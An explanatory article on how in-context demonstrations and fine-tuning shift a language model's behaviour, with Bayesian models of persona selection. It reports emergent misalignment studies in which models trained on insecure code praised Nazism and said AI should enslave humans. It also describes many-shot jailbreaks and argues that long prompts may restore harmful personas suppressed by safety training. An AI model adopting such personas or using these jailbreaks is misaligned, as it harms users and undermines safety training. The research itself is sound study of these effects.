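# In-context examples and fine-tuning as ways to shift a language model's behaviour

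## Two ways to give a model the same examples

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, and on the prompt, the text it receives. There are therefore two ways to use examples of a desired behaviour. In-context learning places them in the prompt before the query, which can change the model's behaviour but leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the already trained model further on the examples, which changes its weights. An example in the prompt is called a demonstration, or shot, while one used to update the weights is called a training example, even if its wording is identical.

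Researchers disagree about how similar in-context examples and fine-tuning are. Some think both update the model's same estimate of which character is speaking, while others think they change the model in different ways.

### Sixteen word pairs

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (494 million weights), the same sixteen word pairs both in the prompt and through fine-tuning. In one of their six tasks, the pairs are opposites, such as birth and death. Each query consists of the label "Input:", a word, and the label "Output:", and the model has to produce the opposite. With only the query in the prompt, the model got none right and usually copied the input.

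To give the examples in context, the researchers wrote the sixteen pairs above the query. The model processes the whole text in a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to next-token probabilities. Accuracy on words outside the sixteen pairs rose to 93.6%.

Fine-tuning starts from the same pairs but presents each input without the others. The training program computes a loss, L = −log p(answer | input), summed over the correct answer's tokens. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the correct answer and grows as the probability of that answer shrinks. The program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate, a small number. (Skianis and Likas used Adam, a common refinement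 that adjusts the step size for each weight.) A step usually averages over a batch of several examples, and one pass through the full set is an epoch. After at most 80 steps, the model scored 90.5% on opposites with no demonstrations in the prompt.

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W₀ normally turns an input a into W₀a. LoRA computes W₀a + BAa instead, where B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These few numbers can still change every entry of the matrix, because BA is the same size as W₀. In the word-pair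 experiment, LoRA altered about 22 million entries, 4.5% of the model, and reached 90.0% on opposites.

### What differs in practice

On this task the two routes end up within a few points of each other, but one practical difference is how long the change lasts. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, describe context as a state that the frozen model computes afresh in every forward pass, whereas fine-tuning writes the data into the weights. If the sixteen pairs are deleted from the prompt, the model goes back to copying its input. A fine-tuned model keeps the change for every later query, including queries on other matters. When Skianis and Likas gave their LoRA-trained models demonstrations of the other five tasks, accuracy averaged 12.6 points lower than the original model's, with wide variation between runs.

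The two methods also require computation at different times. Fine-tuning requires it once, and a LoRA addition does not slow the model down afterwards. Demonstrations add computation to every query, which matters once there are hundreds of them. Developers can reduce this by caching, which means storing the intermediate results for a fixed block of demonstrations and reusing them. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines a large cached block with a few demonstrations chosen to resemble the query. This cuts computation at inference by up to a factor of ten and matches or beats the performance of the best alternative way of selecting demonstrations.

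Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, but fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a provider that offers training as a service.

The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, limits the number of demonstrations but not the number of training examples. Adding demonstrations can lower accuracy or exhaust memory well before the window is full. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 demonstrations to 73% with 512, and the run with 1,024 ran out of memory. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, placed whole training sets in the prompt, but for their largest sets they kept only one document in eight, partly because longer contexts caused interference.

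### Emergent misalignment

Word pairs teach a task, but much of the interest in comparing fine-tuning with in-context examples concerns a broader change in the model's apparent character. The experiment that started this interest used fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in the training set was code with a security vulnerability, with no explanation. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some praised Nazi ideology, and others said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0%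 for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The term applies equally well if the narrow harmful examples are in the prompt.

The 20% rate applies only to those eight questions and that model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models and at about 50% in the later GPT-4.1.

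As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching purposes. This model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code. Since the insecure and educational sets had the same answers, they concluded that the intent the examples imply matters, and not only their content. Nadaf did not find the same contrast when repeating the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and judging answers to the same eight questions. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0%, so the educational version led to more misalignment, if anything.

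All these percentages rely on a language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes the procedure. GPT-4o receives the question and the answer and rates, from 0 to 100, how well the answer accords with human values. It rates coherence on the same scale in response to a separate prompt. Each score is an average of all the numbers GPT-4o might have returned, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers discard answers with coherence below 50, so that incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, and class an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. A rate of 20% therefore means that a fifth of the coherent answers scored below 30, whether slightly or far below.

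Other researchers use different criteria for misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used 44 questions and a stricter grader, which counts only malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and sycophancy, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which kinds had increased. Rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing prompting with training. A comparison within one paper, using the same judge and questions, is much more useful.

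### What counts as an example

The number of examples needs similar care, because it can mean at least three quantities. Lampinen and colleagues built a training set from a hundred invented facts, such as that creatures called femp are more dangerous than creatures called glon. Each fact appears in ten training examples with different opening words, which makes a thousand unique examples. The model sees each example once per epoch, and each time counts as a presentation, so the number of presentations is the number of unique examples times the number of epochs. Across their experiments, Lampinen and colleagues generally used batches of 8 or 16 for 200 to 1,000 steps, which gives 1,600 to 16,000 presentations.

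Prompting has no equivalent of training epochs. Each demonstration normally appears once in the prompt, and although the model processes it again with every new query, nothing accumulates between queries. When Skianis and Likas match sixteen demonstrations with sixteen training examples, they match the number of unique examples, not the number of presentations. If every training step used all sixteen pairs, 80 steps would amount to 1,280 presentations. Repeating examples is also not equivalent to adding new ones. When Betley and colleagues trained an open model on the insecure code for more than one epoch, the probability of misaligned choices levelled off.

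The third unit is the token, which is useful when examples differ in length. A word and its opposite take up a handful of tokens, while a coding request and its answer take up far more. Nadaf, for instance, held the amount of harmful training data at 230,447 tokens while varying how many fields it came from. Tokens still count differently in the two routes. In a prompt, both questions and answers use up the context window. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is commonly computed only on the answers, as in Domingues and colleagues, so the model uses the questions as context but isn't trained to predict them.

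### Activations, directions and steering

Whether the two routes do the same thing inside the model depends on how they affect its activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns a prompt into output. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed between queries, activations change with the text. A model is a stack of layers, and between layers it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds to them. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, and each vector has 896 numbers.

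A direction is a vector in this space along which some trait of the output becomes stronger or weaker. One way to find a direction is to run the model on a query with the sixteen pairs in the prompt, run it again without them, and subtract the second run's activations at the last token from the first's. The average of this difference over many queries is the task vector. Earlier work that Skianis and Likas build on found that adding the task vector to a run without demonstrations reproduces much of the demonstrations' effect. The same subtraction works for fine-tuning, using the model before and after fine-tuning instead of the two prompts.

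Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two such shifts match, regardless of their lengths. For vectors u and v it is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two vectors drawn at random in 896 dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so even a moderate value is informative.

Researchers can steer a model with the same direction they use for measurement. While the model runs, they replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues did this at a middle layer of GPT-4o with a direction they associate with toxic characters. Adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

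### Three senses of "the same representation"

The claim that prompting and training use the same representation can mean that they produce the same outputs, shift the activations in the same direction, or depend on the same cause. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Matching output is the easiest similarity between prompting and fine-tuning to show, and the least informative. In the word-pair experiment, models trained on the sixteen pairs gave the same output as the prompted model on 81 to 83% of test items. But the prompted model's accuracy was near 89% and the LoRA-trained models' was near 88%, so both would be right on about 78% of items even if their errors were independent. Where the prompted model was wrong, the trained models repeated its mistake only 13 to 18% of the time. The agreement also depends on how the query is worded. Under five new wordings,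 the trained models scored between 17 and 30%, while the original model scored 80% with its demonstrations rewritten to match. This comparison favours the prompted model, because its prompt shows the new format sixteen times.

Skianis and Likas found that training and demonstrations shifted the model in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.82 after the last layer. Averaged over all the layers that training affected, the similarity was only 0.41 to 0.54, so the two shifts differed more in earlier layers. Shifts in similar directions need not produce the same outputs. A script that wrote the task vector into the weights produced a shift with a similarity of 0.87, yet its outputs matched the prompted model's on just 58% of items. Conversely, an AI system edited the weights of another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, until it scored 100% on two arithmetic tasks, but the similarity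 to the shift from demonstrations was only 0.01 and 0.00.

Sameness of cause is the most demanding sense, because testing it requires removing a structure and seeing what stops working. Nadaf ran such a test for fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the activations' components along those directions in every forward pass. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas deleting an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The deletion also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have blocked learning as a whole and not just the spread of misalignment beyond the training data. The experiment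 also covers only training. To establish a common cause, the same deletion would have to block the effect of harmful demonstrations in a prompt as well.

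## The view that both routes update one belief about who is speaking

A language model trained on a large share of human writing can continue a text in many voices. On the view set out here, what it writes next depends on the probability it gives to each possible speaker. In-context examples are evidence about who the speaker is, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities before the model reads the prompt. "Belief" means only this probability distribution, which researchers estimate from the model's answers or activations.

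### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the informal version of this view. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of books, articles and forum threads. Predicting what a character will say requires some representation of what that character wants and knows, so the model learns to represent many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". The Assistant is another character, and at first it could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on an input x paired with an output y raises the weight of every hypothesis about the Assistant on which it would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others.

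The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, and the text of a prompt narrows it further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a prompt contains many demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests and the model then complies with a request it would normally refuse. On their account, the demonstrations are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with every request.

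Emergent misalignment has a similar explanation. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is more likely than a competent helper to be malicious or subversive, so training on such code makes those traits more probable in the Assistant. If the user asked for the vulnerability, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. This would explain why Betley and colleagues' educational control stayed aligned, but not why Nadaf didn't find that contrast in a smaller model. Marks and colleagues also cite a harmless case: a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states.

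Under the persona selection model, a language model can still learn new abilities after pretraining. For example, it has to learn the syntax Anthropic uses for calling software tools, because no character in the pretraining data knows it. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona accounts for.

In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader objected that the idea is too flexible. If training on insecure code had left the model benign, its supporters could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless but well-meaning programmers, and counted that as a success too. A co-author replied that the vulnerabilities in the training set appear for no apparent reason, unlike ordinary mistakes, and that no similar story would have been available if the bird names had had no effect. The reader agreed that the bird names were harder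 to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance. The informal version makes few of these, since it gives the direction of the change in behaviour but not how many examples the change should take.

### Evidence on a log-odds scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive a formula that does give numbers, for demonstrations and for steering. They consider only two hypotheses: c, that the target persona is speaking, and c′, that it is not. Let x be a prompt with N demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the odds of c after the prompt are

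p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before any demonstration. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the demonstrations are if the persona is speaking than if it is not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

To get back to a probability, one applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that p(c|x) = σ(log-odds). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to 88% and log-odds of −4 to about 2%. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the persona's answer with exactly this probability. (Equation 5 of their paper has a minus sign in front of the log-odds. With σ as defined here, that would make demonstrations weaken the behaviour. Their definition of the posterior has the sign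 used here.)

Suppose that each answer in the prompt lowers a hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount if it conflicts with that hypothesis and leaves it unchanged if it fits. If all N demonstrations fit the persona c and conflict with the alternative c′, log p(x|c) stays at 0 while log p(x|c′) falls in proportion to N. The log-likelihood ratio therefore grows linearly with N, so the hundredth demonstration adds as much to it as the first.

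In practice, later demonstrations add less evidence. Earlier measurements found that a model's loss on the nth demonstration falls roughly as a power law, A/n^α plus a constant floor. Summing the A/n^α term over N demonstrations gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α) and α lies between 0 and 1. Bigelow and colleagues use this expression for the log likelihood ratio. The discount is an empirical correction, since Bayes' rule does not itself make later independent demonstrations count for less.

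For steering, let d be the direction and m the strength (α in the previous section). Bigelow and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the log-odds of a concept rise linearly with the component along its direction. Adding m·d then raises the log-odds by a·m, where a is a constant that depends on the length of d. Because this shift is the same for every prompt, it works like a change in the prior. Writing b for the log prior odds without steering, the full formula is

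log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The transition point N* is the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes as likely as its alternative. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the persona is already at least as likely as not without any demonstrations.

### A worked example

With the invented values m = 0 (no steering), γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are b + √N and the transition point is b².

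| Log prior odds b | Probability with no demonstrations | Transition point N* |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 4 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 16 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 64 |

Doubling b's distance from zero quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach a probability of 50%. For b = −4, the probability of the persona is 5% after one demonstration, 12% after four, 27% after nine, 50% after sixteen and 88% after thirty-six. Plotted against √N, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The log-odds rise smoothly, but the behaviour hardly changes at first and then changes quickly. With steering of a·m = 2, the probability would reach 50% after four demonstrations instead of sixteen.

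Sixteen demonstrations add 4 to the log-odds whatever the prior. They raise the probability of a persona with b = −2 from 12% to 88%, but that of a persona with b = −8 only from 0.03% to 1.8%. Examples that produce no visible change in behaviour may therefore have shifted the belief as much as examples that produce a large change.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas. One persona is psychopathic, one Machiavellian and one narcissistic. Another subscribes to moral nihilism, and the last believes that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations. The researchers read the probabilities of the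 two answers directly from the model at many steering strengths, and fitted a, b, γ and α to the averages. They left some steering strengths out of the fit and used the formula to predict the model's behaviour at those strengths.

Averaged over the five personas, predicted and measured probabilities on the held-back data correlated at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Predicted and measured transition points correlated at 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 for the same three models, in that order. The formula did equally well on the larger Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which needed only a few demonstrations. Steering and demonstrations also combined as the sum in the formula predicts. With steering towards the persona, a model needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability, and with steering away it needed more.

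These high correlations are limited evidence, because both the predictions and the measurements run from near 0 to near 1, and many S-shaped curves would correlate highly with the data. The held-out data also came from the same personas at other steering strengths. The test therefore shows that the effects of demonstrations and steering add together, but not that b can be predicted for a persona before it is measured.

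The formula also fits a task that involves no character. When the demonstrations swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, the held-out correlation was 0.96. The formula is therefore more general, but its fit is weaker evidence about personas in particular. A good fit supports the idea that the model accumulates evidence for one pattern of answers over another, whether or not the patterns belong to characters.

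The assumptions about steering hold only within limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula worked for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the three harmful traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of nihilism. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards 50%, even after many demonstrations. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The assumption that concept directions are nearly perpendicular can also fail. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger, a side effect that a two-hypothesis formula cannot represent.

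*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the belief in the model's activations instead of inferring it from answers. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of first-person statements from one persona and expressed its activations as a weighted mixture of persona directions. As more statements typical of psychopathy were added, the weight on that persona rose from 0.33 to 0.95. These figures come from the layer that separated the personas best, so they show the effect at its clearest. They still support the claim that the model internally tracks the persona as evidence accumulates, at least for prompting.

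### A scaling law with explicit priors

An earlier formula makes it possible to ask whether training changes the prior or something else. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from a set of possible tasks, each with a prior probability and a probability for every possible example. In the simplified form, P⁺ is the probability that the correct task gives to a demonstration and P⁻ is the probability under the alternatives. Their priors are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, and K measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. After n demonstrations, the expected probability of the next correct example is

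[ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)].

This is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the current belief in each. The log-odds between the two are log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn·log(P⁺/P⁻), which is again a prior plus accumulated evidence. Unlike in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the probability levels off at P⁺, which may be well below 100%, and the evidence grows in proportion to n, with no discount. Doubling the distance of the log prior odds from zero therefore doubles the number of demonstrations needed, whereas in the worked example it quadruples that number.

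Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models they had trained from scratch on text from five artificial random processes, each equally common. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. They then fitted the law to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The law's predictions had a normalised error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law, the best alternative. On complete curves, however, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well. The same was true for seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, where most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian account is compatible with the behaviour of language models but that they have not proved it.

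The training results are more relevant to the comparison with fine-tuning. In the small models, light supervised training on one process mostly changed the fitted priors and left the per-example probabilities alone. Preference training, which raises the probability of one answer relative to a rejected one, changed those probabilities as well. These results give some direct support to the claim that fine-tuning moves the prior, but only for small amounts of supervised training.

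### Adding fine-tuning to the sum

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, apply the same reasoning to both routes. Weird generalisation is the adoption of a whole persona from narrow facts that are harmless one by one. In their main experiment the facts are first-person details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as being born in Austria near the German border. Berczi and colleagues propose that

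log-odds(persona) = prior + Δ_SFT + Δ_ICL,

where Δ_SFT is the shift from supervised fine-tuning and Δ_ICL the shift from demonstrations in the prompt. If Δ_ICL takes the form that Bigelow and colleagues found, the transition point without steering becomes

N* = [−(b + Δ_SFT)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the worked example with b = −4, fine-tuning towards the persona with Δ_SFT = 2 would lower the transition point from 16 demonstrations to 4. Fine-tuning away from it with Δ_SFT = −4 would raise the transition point to 64.

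Berczi and colleagues introduce the fine-tuning term as a postulate. Bigelow and colleagues tested steering, not training, so their experiments don't show that a weight update has the same effect, though it could. Berczi and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve fits results from prompts of biographical facts, and that contrary demonstrations can partly undo a fine-tuned persona. Both findings are consistent with the equation, but neither shows whether the two shifts add together. Testing that would require varying the amount of training and the number of demonstrations together and fitting one formula to the results, which Berczi and colleagues list as future work.

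The equation also does not specify how Δ_SFT depends on the number of training examples, the number of epochs or the learning rate. Another commenter on the persona selection model suggested that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian updating only with the right settings, and that the usual settings give each new document more weight than a pretraining document had. If so, the view does not imply that one training example always has the same effect as a fixed number of demonstrations, and researchers have to measure the ratio for each training setup.

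Berczi and colleagues also offer a reason why narrow facts should bring out a whole persona. The model could account for the answers with a separate exception for each question, or with one hypothesis about the speaker. If, for illustration, each exception has a prior probability of one in ten, ten independent exceptions have a joint prior of one in ten billion. A persona with a prior of one in a million that predicts all ten answers is then ten thousand times more probable. This Bayesian form of Occam's razor applies whether the facts are in the prompt or in the training set.

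One of their results fits this argument poorly. The archaic bird names that produce a nineteenth-century voice through fine-tuning had essentially no such effect in the prompt, even with up to 90 demonstrations. Two other datasets, on German cities and Israeli dishes, also failed as prompts. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting works only if pretraining has supplied a coherent and widely represented persona. But fine-tuning on the bird names elicits a persona, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation. A supporter could answer that training, with its repeated presentations, supplies more evidence than 90 demonstrations do. This is possible, but until we know how much evidence a training presentation provides relative to a demonstration, almost any difference in the number of examples each route needs can be explained this way.

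Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a mathematical reason to expect the two routes to agree. Suppose each task is a random draw from a prior, and the examples of a task are independent draws from that task. The predictor with the lowest expected loss then averages the predictions of all tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the demonstrations. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, pretraining on many tasks leads to this predictor. Fine-tuning reduces the loss on the training answers, which brings the model's outputs closer to the distribution those answers came from. If the answers came from this same predictor, both routes approximate it.

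The last condition is hard to meet. The training answers in the emergent misalignment experiments are a fixed set of insecure programs, not samples from an ideal Bayesian predictor. The loss contains no term for the prior, so enough training can push the model towards reproducing these programs, however low the prior probability of their author. Even where the conditions hold, Fan's argument covers only the model's outputs, not what changes inside it.

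### What the view predicts

A persona with a low prior should take many examples to bring out, whether they are demonstrations in the prompt or training examples. Light fine-tuning should move the demonstration curve without changing its shape, so that b changes while γ and α stay the same. This can be tested even when training has no visible effect. With b = −8 in the worked example, fine-tuning with Δ_SFT = 2 raises the persona's probability from 0.03% to 0.25%, which an ordinary evaluation could easily miss, but the transition point would fall from 64 demonstrations to 36. If fine-tuning instead changed how much the model learned from each demonstration, a shift in the prior would not fully describe its effect.

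The view also predicts how far a behaviour spreads. Examples that make a character more probable should also bring out that character's other traits. If both routes produce the behaviour equally strongly in the examples' own field, they should bring out the other traits equally too. If the log-odds of bad advice in each field are a linear function of one shared belief, then the log-odds in any two fields are linear functions of each other. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found nearly this pattern after fine-tuning, using the probit transformation, which stretches probabilities much as log-odds do. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured the same behaviour in others. For all 14 pairs of fields in their main comparison, one straight line accounted for about 90% or more of the variance across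 models and training settings. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line.

However, the slope also depended on which layers they trained. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, it was 0.63 with only the first three layers trained and 0.37 with only the last three. A single shared belief would not produce this difference, because the same strength of behaviour in the training field should lead to the same spread to other fields, whichever layers were trained. The difference did not appear for sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues compared fine-tuned and steered models, so whether demonstrations put a model on the same line remains to be tested.

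If this view is right, both routes should shift activations along persona directions that existed before either was applied. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Training data, instructions and demonstrations can all shift activations along these directions. One finding by Bigelow and colleagues fits this view less well. They calculated steering vectors from prompts with demonstrations and scaled them to the length of the vector from a prompt without any. The rescaled vectors had a weaker effect than that vector, and the researchers could not explain why.

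Even if both routes move the same persona directions, a change of speaker may leave other parts of the model untouched. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then gave Llama-3.3-70B fifteen historical personas through instructions, demonstrations or fine-tuning. All three methods changed what the model said but had little effect on its internal representation of truth. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, persona fine-tuning raised the score of false claims that the character would have believed by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment raised the score of false statements about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28. Persona fine-tuning was therefore closer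 in its effect to prompting than to the other kind of fine-tuning, which counts against a simple division between the two routes. A single number for the log-odds of a persona cannot represent this difference either.

Berczi and colleagues accept a related limit. One reader's model had described the person the facts were about instead of speaking as him. They replied to the reader that prompted personas are largely role-play, and that early experiments suggest this is less true of fine-tuned personas.

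The last prediction is that demonstrations of ordinary assistant behaviour should cancel a fine-tuned persona, because the terms add, and that more training should require more demonstrations. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a model whose log-odds stand at 6 after training needs 36 contrary demonstrations to return to even odds, and one at 12 needs 144. The term N^(1−α) has no upper limit, so enough demonstrations should overcome any finite shift, although the number may exceed the context window. A persona that stayed equally strong however many contrary demonstrations were added would be evidence against the view. By the same arithmetic, if safety training only lowers the prior of a harmful persona, more demonstrations are needed to restore that persona, but a long enough prompt will still bring it back.

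## The view that training and prompting work in different ways

On the opposing view, fine-tuning on harmful examples teaches the model a way of responding to certain inputs rather than selecting a character. That way of responding carries over to other inputs to the extent that the model represents them as similar, so the effect should weaken as inputs become less like the training data. A prompt instead sets a role for the whole conversation, so its effect should not depend on the topic of the next question.

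A gradient step gives some reason to expect this fading. Suppose a training example produces the activation a as input to a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output Wa. One step changes W by −η·g·aᵀ. If a new query produces the input b, the matrix's output for that query changes by −η·g·(a·b). For b of a given length, this change is largest when b lies along the same line as a, and zero when the two are perpendicular. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and changes many layers, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to measure how similar new queries are to the training inputs.

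### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the evaluation, they drew 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real requests to chatbots. They instructed a small model to be evil, had it answer every prompt, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50 on a 100-point harm scale. This removed prompts that leave little room for a harmful answer.

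Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activation at the last token of each prompt. They averaged the activations for the training prompts into a single vector, the centroid, and defined a prompt's distance from the training data as one minus the cosine similarity between its activation and the centroid. GPT-5.4 then scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between distance and mean harm. A correlation of −1 would mean that harm falls with every step away from the training data. It averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. The same calculation on the models before fine-tuning gave −0.07, so the pattern comes from the training.

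The figure of −0.73 describes a trend across bins and overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because averaging over 20 prompts hides most of the variation among them. It also comes from the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting, although the pattern appears in many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used individual questions' activations before fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50% of the variance in alignment scores afterwards. The training data probably explain some of the rest, since the same model trained on different datasets did not misbehave on the same questions.

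A second concern is that distance may partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. Li and colleagues found that open-ended prompts lie closer to the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 settings. Such prompts also leave more room for harmful answers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how easily prompts allow a coherent harmful answer, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment after fine-tuning. The four insecure-code settings are less affected by this concern, because Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and open-endedness in them.

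Askin and colleagues also tested whether misalignment spreads more by topic or by task. They built a grid of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model on harmful answers from one cell at a time, and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same topic, which supports the idea that fine-tuning generalises by similarity. But when they trained the misaligned models on good answers, data from almost any single cell brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. If fine-tuning only had local effects, the repair should also have been weaker on less similar prompts, so a shared belief about the speaker explains it more easily.

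### Data format and misalignment directions

Li and colleagues also changed the format of training data while keeping the content. They rewrote harmful medical advice as requests to complete a function that returns the same advice. They did the same with another dataset that causes emergent misalignment, which contains odd aesthetic preferences such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Conversely, they rewrote insecure code as advice to a programmer. Misalignment on the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average.

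If training data mattered only as evidence of their author's character, bad medical advice should be about as strong evidence inside a function as outside one. The drop therefore favours the view that the form of the inputs matters. But Li and colleagues describe drops in both directions, and closeness to the evaluation questions can't explain why insecure code would have less effect when it is turned into advice. The rewriting itself may have made the examples less effective, for instance by making them less natural.

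In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found this only for datasets with a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the same medical advice in two formats gave directions with a similarity of only 0.46.

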